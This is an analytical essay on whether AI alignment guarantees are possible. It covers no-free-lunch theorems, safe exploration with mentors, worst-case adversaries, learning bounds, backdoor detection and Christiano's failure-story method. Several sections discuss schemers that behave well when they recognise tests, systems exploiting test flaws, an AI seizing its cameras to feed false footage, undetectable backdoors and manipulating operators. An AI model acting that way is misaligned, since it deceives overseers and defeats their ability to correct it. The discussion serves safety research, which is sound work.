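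An agent can instead weigh the odds and stop exploring. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI chooses whatever maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable worlds. Cohen and colleagues work through a simplified case. A safe action always pays 1/2. A speculative action pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or, with prior probability 1/2, never pays. At the start, one try is worth making because its expected value is 0.5875, against 0.5 for playing safe. After a failed try in round 100, the probability that the speculative action will ever pay is down to 1/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent gives up, and if the payments start in round 101, it never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

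But an agent that stops exploring depends heavily on its prior, and a bad prior can keep it following a poor policy. For any computable policy, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior from two parts, weighted in the ratio 1 to ε. The first is a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once it departs. The second is an ordinary mixture of all computable worlds. With ε = 0.01, the agent expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward from any departure, so it keeps following the policy as long as doing so would earn more than that under the ordinary mixture. For example, it sticks with a policy that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, although tossing a coin would do better.

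The agent never sees evidence against the punishing world, because that world and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions until the agent departs from its policy. A pure predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, so it learns from its errors. The choice of programming language therefore makes only a bounded difference to how many mistakes a simplicity-based predictor makes, but its effect on an agent has no such bound. With ε = 0.01, the language behind the bad prior needs at most seven extra bits to run any ordinary program.

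Leike and Hutter also derive a result very like the equal-average theorem from a prior based on program length. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two actions. They define a programming language in which every program starts with m arbitrary bits, one for each step, that determine whether the two actions swap roles at that step. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so every policy has the same expected reward. The language is contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to change whenever m does.

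Their dominance result contrasts with Belot's better rivals, which depend on a standard that forgives early mistakes. When rewards count from the start, every policy is undominated in the class of all computable worlds, because for any rival, some world rewards the original policy forever and punishes the rival forever from the point where the two first differ.

Leike and Hutter discuss two remedies, and neither is satisfactory. One is to look for a natural programming language, perhaps by requiring short translations to and from some reference language, but the choice then depends entirely on the reference language. The other is to make the agent explore more, but they note that the known way of doing this requires actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward.

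### Getting the knowledge from someone else

The more promising ways around the problem give the agent information it could not safely collect on its own. In Kosoy's version, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and then see what the advisor did and what happened. The advisor must never make an irreversible mistake and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. The agent keeps a list of candidate worlds, each paired with a hypothesis about how the advisor behaves there. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every candidate still on the list, and otherwise it delegates.

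In the two-door case, one request is enough. The agent sees the advisor open the right door, which the advisor would never do in world B, so the agent rules out B.

Kosoy proves that if the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the share of reward it loses falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the bound on the number of delegations rises only tenfold. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and candidate worlds, and that the true world is among the candidates.

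The advisor supplies all the knowledge. Someone who does not know which door is fatal cannot avoid it in both worlds, so no ignorant advisor meets Kosoy's conditions. Kosoy replies that for any task a person can do, the knowledge already exists and the difficulty is passing it on. This is a good answer for surgery, but a much weaker one for a system several steps into a plan nobody would have started.

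Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which works in any computable world. It explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Since it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In the long run it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided its hypotheses include the mentor's actual policy and its planning horizon doesn't keep growing.

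They tried an approximate version on a 10 by 10 grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. A mentor with a perfect map is a generous assumption. Cohen and colleagues also say that only the exploration is safe, so Mentee could still cause a disaster by doing what it wrongly believes is best.

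They prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated to think of, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it.

Without an advisor, the agent may be able to start from a few actions that it knows are safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an "expanding safety envelope", in which the agent explores with its known safe actions to discover others, then repeats the process with the larger set. The agent is then measured only against the best policy that uses actions discoverable in this way. In the two-door case, it would have to find a safe way to see behind the doors, such as a window, before opening either. According to the overview, the discovery of new safe actions can at best be approximate when the set of possible worlds is rich.

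All these schemes depend on the agent recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that unfamiliar situations are inevitable in general settings, and that nobody can deal with the resulting uncertainty by writing or learning a universally correct reward function in advance. It therefore treats detecting unfamiliar situations as a research question in its own right. Researchers have studied this widely for tasks like image classification, but much less for systems that act.

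### When something is looking for the bad case

In the two-door case nobody arranged the doors. If an enemy arranges them, knowing that the chooser goes left nine times out of ten, the enemy will make the left door fatal and the chance of disaster will be 90 per cent. A worst-case guarantee describes what happens when such an enemy picks the world, so it is the right kind of guarantee when there is an enemy.

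Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes an adversary from ordinary bad luck. Suppose that one in a million of the actions available to an AI system would be catastrophic and would get past its overseers. A system that takes 1,000 actions at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of taking one of these. A system trying to cause a catastrophe that can examine a billion candidates is virtually certain to find one.

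If the overseers close 99 per cent of the gaps, the careless system's risk falls to 0.001 per cent, but the hostile system still succeeds with a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a tiny fraction of possible actions are devastating.

An imperfect test looks more useful for training than against an adversary, because training does not search for harmful systems. Suppose that half the systems training might produce are misaligned, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those and passes all the others. One in 11 of the systems that pass is misaligned, so the imperfect test provides most of the benefit of a perfect one.

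The 90 per cent figure is meaningless, however, if a system recognises the test and aims to pass it. Training against the test is also worse than only applying it, because training favours whatever passes, including systems that have learned to exploit the test's flaws. This happens even when no one is hostile.

Yao insists on worst cases on the grounds that capable systems would seek them out. That is correct for a misaligned system with the skill and opportunity to search, and the concern also applies to a well-behaved system if some of its users are looking for ways to misuse it. But when a system has the intended aims and receives ordinary requests, neither the system nor its users are searching for worst cases. So Yao's claim can't show that alignment is impossible without assuming that the system is misaligned or that somebody hostile has access to it. Even then, the relevant failures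 are those an adversary could find, which may be far fewer than all the failures that exist. Shlegeris allows people to dismiss a far-fetched disaster by arguing that the bad actions are too hard for an adversary to find.

Yao's second argument comes from risk management. Regulators often require accidents that could kill more people to be rarer. If they accept an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, and keep frequency times deaths constant, they would accept one that kills 10 million once in a billion years. The tolerable error rate therefore shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite level of capability, and it is still a limit on how often disasters happen. Strict tolerances are a reason for more evidence, but only an adversary makes it necessary to consider every case that can be found.

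Shlegeris also gives reasons for studying worst cases even if they are unlikely. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, since a method that survives this will also work in easier conditions. Researchers who are fairly optimistic may concentrate on unusually bad scenarios, where their work makes the most difference. Small risks can also add up. If 100 independent failures each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 per cent. Mary Phuong, who helped with the essay, suggests asking separately when we should believe that things will go badly and when we should work on the possibility that they will. An impossibility claim about the actual world has to rest on an answer to the first question.

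### How many worlds, and which ones

One can therefore test any proof that alignment is impossible by checking which worlds it relies on, how many there are, and whether each is plausible given what people already know. The table applies this test to several arguments.

| Argument | Worlds it relies on | Are they plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-average theorem for classification | Every labelling, all with equal weight | No, wherever answers to similar cases are related |
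| The curious agent of Cohen and colleagues | For each risky act, worlds where one more try brings maximum reward forever | Hardly ever |
| Guessing a random password | One for each possible password | Yes, all of them |
| A reward function and its exact opposite | Two | Rarely both |
| Two doors | Two | It depends on the doors |

In the password example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent types in bits one at a time, and a wrong password sends it back to the beginning. No mistake is irreversible and each world has a short description, but a random 40-bit password still takes about 550 billion attempts on average to guess. A proof can therefore rely on an enormous number of worlds and still be correct about the real one.

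The proof of the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed for their argument about preferences needs only a reward function and its opposite. But nobody seriously believes that Anna wants the exact opposite of everything she seems to want. A less extreme pair might be harder to dismiss. For example, a patient might or might not want to hear a bad prognosis, and a wrong guess can't be taken back.

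For a pair of doors, the risk of disaster is at least the probability of the less likely world. Someone who gives one world a probability of 5 per cent and the other 95 per cent, and must choose without further evidence, has at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

The most troubling pair for alignment is a system with the intended aims and a schemer that behaves identically whenever it recognises a test. Results from tests that the schemer recognises have d = 0, so no number of them can separate the two. One better-placed test was enough to tell Agarwal's two threshold systems apart, and inspecting a system's internals might do the same for schemers. Suppose an inspection flagged 80 per cent of schemers and 10 per cent of other systems. Then d would be 0.7, and a developer who rejected only the flagged systems would release 20 per cent of schemers and reject 10 per cent of good systems.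 Nobody has measured these rates for real schemers, and a schemer that knew about the inspection might try to lower its chance of being flagged.

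## Guarantees over a stated class of worlds

A developer who could defend the figures for that inspection could promise that it would catch about four in five schemers. The promise would hold only in worlds where the figures are right. Most of the guarantees that survive the no-free-lunch theorems are likewise limited to a stated class of worlds.

### Methods with two inputs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods have always been conditional, because they take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user chooses. Empirical risk minimisation picks the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the data, so it cannot be applied until someone supplies a class. A Bayesian method likewise needs a prior.

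Once the user has fixed a class, the method and the class form a single rule from data to answers. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to that rule, so it does badly in some worlds. A different class may suit those worlds, so it makes little sense to ask which worlds the method suits without specifying a class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think we can fairly demand only that the method do as well as possible relative to whatever class the user gives it.

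Empirical risk minimisation meets this demand. Suppose the class F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one distribution. In every such world, the method's expected error exceeds that of the best member of F by at most:

> √( ln|F| / 2n )

They prove a similar bound for a simple form of cross-validation, which trains k candidate learners on half of the data and keeps the one that does best on the other half. The chosen learner's expected error is at most √(ln k / n) higher than that of the best candidate. With n = 10,000 examples, choosing among 100 learners adds at most about 2 percentage points to the expected error, and choosing among a million adds at most about 4.

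A reviewer objected that empirical risk minimisation is biased whatever hypothesis class it uses, because it assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and call it a "meta-bias". They reply that the learning problem already includes this assumption, since it specifies independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the bias is provably good for this problem. The oatmeal histories had no such specification, so the bound does not apply to them.

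An alignment method can be justified in the same way. Its second input would be a set of candidate standards of acceptable conduct, and its guarantee would cover the worlds where the overseers' real standard is in that set.

### A million candidate standards

Let H be such a set of rules, each of which classifies every possible request as acceptable or not. The overseers give verdicts on m requests, drawn independently from the distribution of requests the system will later receive. The learner then picks any rule in H that agrees with all m verdicts.

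A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of requests agrees with one random verdict with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m verdicts with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every verdict is at most |H| × e^(−εm). That chance is no more than δ if:

> m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.01 and H contains 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. Then ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and dividing their sum by ε gives about 1,847. So about 1,850 verdicts give the learner at least a 99 per cent chance of learning a rule that is wrong on at most 1 per cent of requests. This holds whichever rule in H is the overseers' own, and the calculation assigns the rules no prior probabilities.

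The number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of H. Each doubling of H adds only about 69 examples, so a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules needs about 70,000. But the number becomes impractical when H contains every possible rule. There are about 1.07 billion inputs of 30 bits, and 2 to the power of that number of yes-or-no rules on them. For this class the bound requires about 74 billion examples, 69 times as many as there are inputs.

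The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so even a very large figure does not prove that fewer would fail. The no-universal-learner theorem does prove this for samples of up to half the number of inputs, here about 537 million.

The derivation does not use the assumption that the true standard belongs to H. In any world, the chance that at least one rule in H with an error rate above 1 per cent agrees with all 1,847 verdicts is at most 1 per cent. The assumption only ensures that some rule in H agrees with them all. If the true standard is outside H and no rule in H comes close to it, the developer will almost certainly find that no rule fits.

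They can then settle for the rule with the fewest mistakes, but this takes more data. By Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bound, 1,847 verdicts bring that rule's expected error within about 6 percentage points of the best rule's in H, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point takes about 69,000. If the best rule in H is wrong about 30 per cent of requests, a guarantee of coming close to it is of little use.

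### One request in a million

An error rate of 1 per cent allows 10,000 wrong answers in a million requests, and the bound does not limit how bad any of them is. Two rules in H might differ only on a request that arrives once in a million times and where a wrong answer would be catastrophic. The chance that 1,847 verdicts include that request is about 0.2 per cent. If they don't include it, the two rules look the same, and the learner may pick either.

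More data helps only slowly. By the same bound, it takes about 18.5 million verdicts to be confident that the rule is right on every request whose probability is at least one in a million.

A different class can turn an average guarantee into an exact one. One such class consists of the 20 rules that each copy or reverse one of ten bits. If all inputs are equally probable, any two of these rules disagree on at least half of them. So if the correct rule is in the class, any rule from the class with an error rate below one half makes no errors. Rare catastrophes are a problem for classes containing functions that agree on almost all inputs but disagree on the ones that matter. The set of functions that a large neural network can compute contains many such functions, since a small change to a network can alter its behaviour on very few inputs.

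### Catching a planted trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where an attacker deliberately makes a near-identical copy of a system. The copy contains a *backdoor*, a change that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no feasible inspection of the system reveals it. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender the easier task of checking each input as it arrives and flagging the trigger.

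They define success through a game in which the attacker knows the defender's method:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, now knowing x*, chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which. The defender can read the full description of the function.

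Defence is possible because the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, x*. Let F be the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and let all inputs be equally probable. If the attacker could see x* first, they would choose an f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a function that outputs 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than chance.

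In the actual game, f is chosen before the trigger x*, so the one input where f outputs 1 is almost certainly not x*. The attacker can therefore change the output at x* only by moving the 1 there. A defender who flags an input whenever the function outputs 1 on it will almost never be wrong.

How well the defender can do in general depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which F contains every possible labelling. The class of functions with a single 1 has VC dimension one, because none of them equals 1 on two inputs. The proof of the no-universal-learner theorem fails for any class with a VC dimension below 2n. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the defender has unlimited computing time, its highest achievable probability of winning is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant times d × ε, where d is the VC dimension.

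The winning method tries to predict how the original function would have answered the current input. The defender samples the given function's behaviour, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed, and predicts the answer from it. They repeat this with fresh samples, take a majority vote, and raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function's answer. For a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 examples, and the defender is wrong at most about 1.5 times in 10,000. For a VC dimension of 100,000, the same calculation gives no assurance.

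If F contains every function, the attacker can flip only the answer at the trigger. The result is another member of F, as ordinary as the original, so the defender has no evidence of the change. A guarantee against a hostile opponent therefore exists here for a limited class but not for the class of all functions.

The voting method is too slow for large problems. A fast defence exists if a fast algorithm can learn F from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its key, builds a second circuit that gives the opposite answer at the trigger, and scrambles both so that nobody can feasibly find the difference. No fast detector does noticeably better than chance. A defender with unlimited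 time would almost always win, so the circuit's description contains enough information to expose the backdoor, but extracting that information takes too long.

Decision trees show how much a known structure can help. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally probable, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in 10¹⁸. The defender only has to count the tests the tree applies to the given input and raise the alarm if there are 30 or more.

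A leaf 30 questions deep receives at most one input in 2³⁰. The probability that a random input reaches any leaf that deep is below 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so false alarms are very rare. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and b in the altered one. Every input that gives the same answers to all those questions also gets the altered response, and these make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. The attacker may change the response to at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, so a + b is at least 60. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 30, which puts b above 30. The method takes no longer than running the tree once, and it detects a change far too rare for testing to find.

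A schemer differs from a planted backdoor in two relevant ways. Nobody fixed an honest version of it before the trigger was drawn, and it would misbehave when it judged that it could get away with it, rather than on a randomly drawn trigger. Large networks can compute any circuit of moderate size, so the negative result applies to them as a class. A fast defence for trained networks would therefore have to use some fact about which networks training produces.

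### When brute force is optimal

Widening the class to all functions makes success impossible in the backdoor game but trivial in some other problems. Dalrymple calls worst-case problems trivial because a brute-force search already solves them optimally, and he concludes that progress requires average-case evaluation, which he considers harder.

Suppose a coin is in one of a million boxes or in none of them, and the boxes are otherwise unrelated. Any search that never opens the same box twice takes a million tries in the worst case, and no search can guarantee fewer. Every order of opening the boxes is therefore equally good by the worst-case standard. If each box instead contains a note with the correct direction to the coin, a search that starts in the middle and halves the range each time needs at most 20 tries. Once we consider only worlds with truthful notes, the worst-case standard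 can therefore be used to choose between searches.

The best possible worst case may also be unacceptable, since a million tries is too many for most purposes. Another participant in the same discussion as Dalrymple agreed that good predictions in the worst case are impossible, but thought it sensible to aim for low regret, meaning a small loss compared with the best available alternative. The participant hoped that building a robot that does not deliberately kill its owner is a similarly sensible worst-case aim, but admitted that nobody yet knows whether it is feasible.

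### Stories about how a method fails

Paul Christiano, one of the backdoor researchers, has built a research programme around a worst-case aim of this kind, which he describes in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most techniques avoid it depends on how neural networks learn and generalise, which nobody fully understands. He looks for a technique that would work however those facts turn out, and that reduces performance so little that developers would still use it.

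He alternates between proposing a training procedure and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. One such story is enough to reject the proposal, and he doesn't have to show that it is likely.

Christiano's first example is a system that predicts what its cameras would record if it carried out a plan, then chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters and finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and feeds them false footage, which looks better than any real outcome could. Christiano sees no contradiction between this story and what he knows about the world, so the proposal fails.

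A second proposal adds AI assistants that help the raters spot such consequences. It fails because the system may have learned facts about off-camera events in a way the assistants cannot reproduce. A third requires the system to use an account of the world that people can understand. In Christiano's first story against this proposal, the system simulated the world atom by atom. He dropped the story when he noticed that a computer cannot do this for a world that contains it. A version in which the system uses a less detailed but equally alien account of the world avoids this flaw.

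The discarded story shows which worlds the method covers. A failure story has to be consistent with what people know, and Christiano sometimes narrows the set of worlds further. When every proposal seems to fail and he can think of no new one, he re-examines the stories. He may then add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. One such assumption is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds, roughly, that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. In the terms of this debate, he starts with W as the set of plausible worlds and explicitly states each further restriction.

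The equal-average theorem relies on worlds in which a coin toss decides every verdict. Those worlds contradict what everyone knows about overseers, so they are not failure stories in Christiano's sense, and the theorem does not make his task hopeless.

Still, a critic of the method offered a story that seems to defeat any proposal. However carefully people train a system, they will overlook some circumstance, the system will learn a rule that works everywhere except there, and the circumstance will then arise. This is close to an informal version of the no-universal-learner theorem. Christiano agrees that one can start from such a story, but he wants it to specify what the system learned, why training produced that rather than something that fits the training data even better, and why the rule leads to disaster in the new circumstance instead of an ordinary mistake. Sometimes the answers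 contradict each other, so the story is not coherent.

Nobody can fill in every detail, so Christiano stops when he has tested a story for a while and it still holds up. The critic accepted this as a description of the method but did not feel able to apply it, because it depends so much on intuition about when to stop.

A commenter on *My research methodology* raised the same difficulty by asking what counts as plausible. If almost any conceivable story does, the method amounts to paranoia about everything that is physically possible. If the standard is strict, the method amounts to checking that failure is not the most likely outcome. Christiano answered that plausibility is a spectrum and needs no firm line. The most plausible remaining story should become less plausible over time, until it is obviously implausible. He told another commenter that he treats a story as plausible until someone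 proves otherwise, so a story needs little support to count against a proposal.

This answer works as a guide to research, because a researcher only needs to know which problem to attack next. It works less well as the definition of a guarantee, because two people with different intuitions about plausibility could disagree about whether a proposal has passed, and neither could point to a class of worlds that settles the matter.

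Christiano puts the chance of finding a strategy that survives this test at 25 to 50 per cent. He bases the estimate largely on optimistic intuitions, including his progress over ten years and his sense that theoretical problems often yield either a solution or a clear reason why none exists. He would also count finding such a reason as a kind of success. Some commenters thought him too hopeful. One defended him by comparing AI systems to bridges, since most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet new bridges hardly ever do. Another replied that this comparison assumes somebody can sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for alignment.

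Even success would fall short of proof, since Christiano expects at best some convincing arguments and a few years of failed attempts to find a failure story, followed by a great deal of practical work. Another commenter pointed out that a strategy may have a plausible failure story even if nobody has thought of one. Christiano agrees but thinks this will matter only once we have a strategy for which nobody can think of a failure story, and that we are a long way from that.

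### Proofs about a described world

One way to avoid arguing over plausibility is to define the class of worlds mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Their framework has three parts: a *world model*, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world as the model describes it.

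A water tank that overflows at 100 litres is a small example of such a guarantee. In every world in the class, water flows in at no more than 5 litres a minute, and a drain removing 8 litres a minute opens fully within two minutes of a command. The controller gives the command when the level reaches 80 litres. At most 10 more litres can arrive before the drain opens, and after that the level falls, so it never exceeds 90. The proof covers every pattern of inflow within the limit, including one chosen by an adversary. It needs no training data and does not assign weights to worlds.

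If a burst pipe delivers 12 litres a minute, the level reaches 104 before the drain opens. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover a world with this inflow. The remedy is to measure the inflow and shut off the supply when it passes 5 litres a minute. That measurement checks one assumption while the system runs, much as the defender in the backdoor game checks one input at a time.

The hard part is writing the description. Suppose the controller is an AI system that can also send messages, and it persuades an operator to open a second inlet. The proof does not cover this case because the description does not include operators. Adding them would require a mathematical account of how people respond to messages, and nobody has derived one from first principles. It would have to be learned from data, so it would have the same limits as any other learned rule. The tank's guarantee is strong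 because the description covers a small world, and an AI system that can do more has more ways to cause events that the description leaves out.

### Whether the real world is in the class

The value of any such guarantee depends on δ, the chance of failure in the worlds it covers, and q, the chance that the actual world is not one of them. The total chance of failure is at most δ + q. If a proof brings δ down to one in a billion but its description of the world has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the bound on the total is still about 1 per cent. Widening the class would then be more useful than reducing δ further, and it may require few extra verdicts, as the figure of 69 for each doubling of H suggests.

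If no rule in H fits the overseers' verdicts, the true standard is not in H. If some rule fits 1,847 of them, it is probably close to the truth, whether or not the truth is in H. The second inference depends on the verdicts being independent draws from the distribution the system will face later, and past data cannot establish that.

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. If no request becomes more than five times as common after release as it was in training, a rule's error rate can rise from 1 per cent to at most 5 per cent. But the factor of five needs justification, and no factor covers a kind of request that never appeared in training.

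Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have escaped this problem. The choice of class still needs defending, which starts the same regress of assumptions as any other inference from experience. They expect the regress to lead quickly out of machine learning, to assumptions that did not come from an algorithm, and so to Hume's original problem of induction. This helps somewhat in practice, because people have centuries of experience defending assumptions about drains and pipes, but they have much less with assumptions about AI systems more capable than themselves.

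Cryptography has the longest record of guarantees with stated assumptions, and attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in the field, asked Christiano why this record did not make him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that for almost any practical system with such a proof, someone with a theoretical background could quickly describe attacks that the proof does not cover. In his experience, theorists usually know about these gaps, and nobody closes them because few people care enough about security. If he is right, the assumptions failed in ways people could have foreseen. But he conceded that working through concrete cases of subtly mistaken analyses might change his mind.

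Cryptographers can at least learn from a breach which assumption was wrong and correct it in the next system. If an alignment failure is irreversible, the stated class of worlds can't be checked this way, and the search for missing worlds has to happen beforehand.

For the neural networks behind current AI systems, it is difficult even to say which class is at issue. With empirical risk minimisation, the user chooses the class and can specify it exactly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in deep learning the line between the method and the class is much more contentious, and that it is not clear that the remaining question of justification depends on the choice of a well-defined class. The training procedure, architecture and data together make some rules far more likely than others, and no one has written down which. A developer would have to identify the class before arguing that the real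 world lies inside it.
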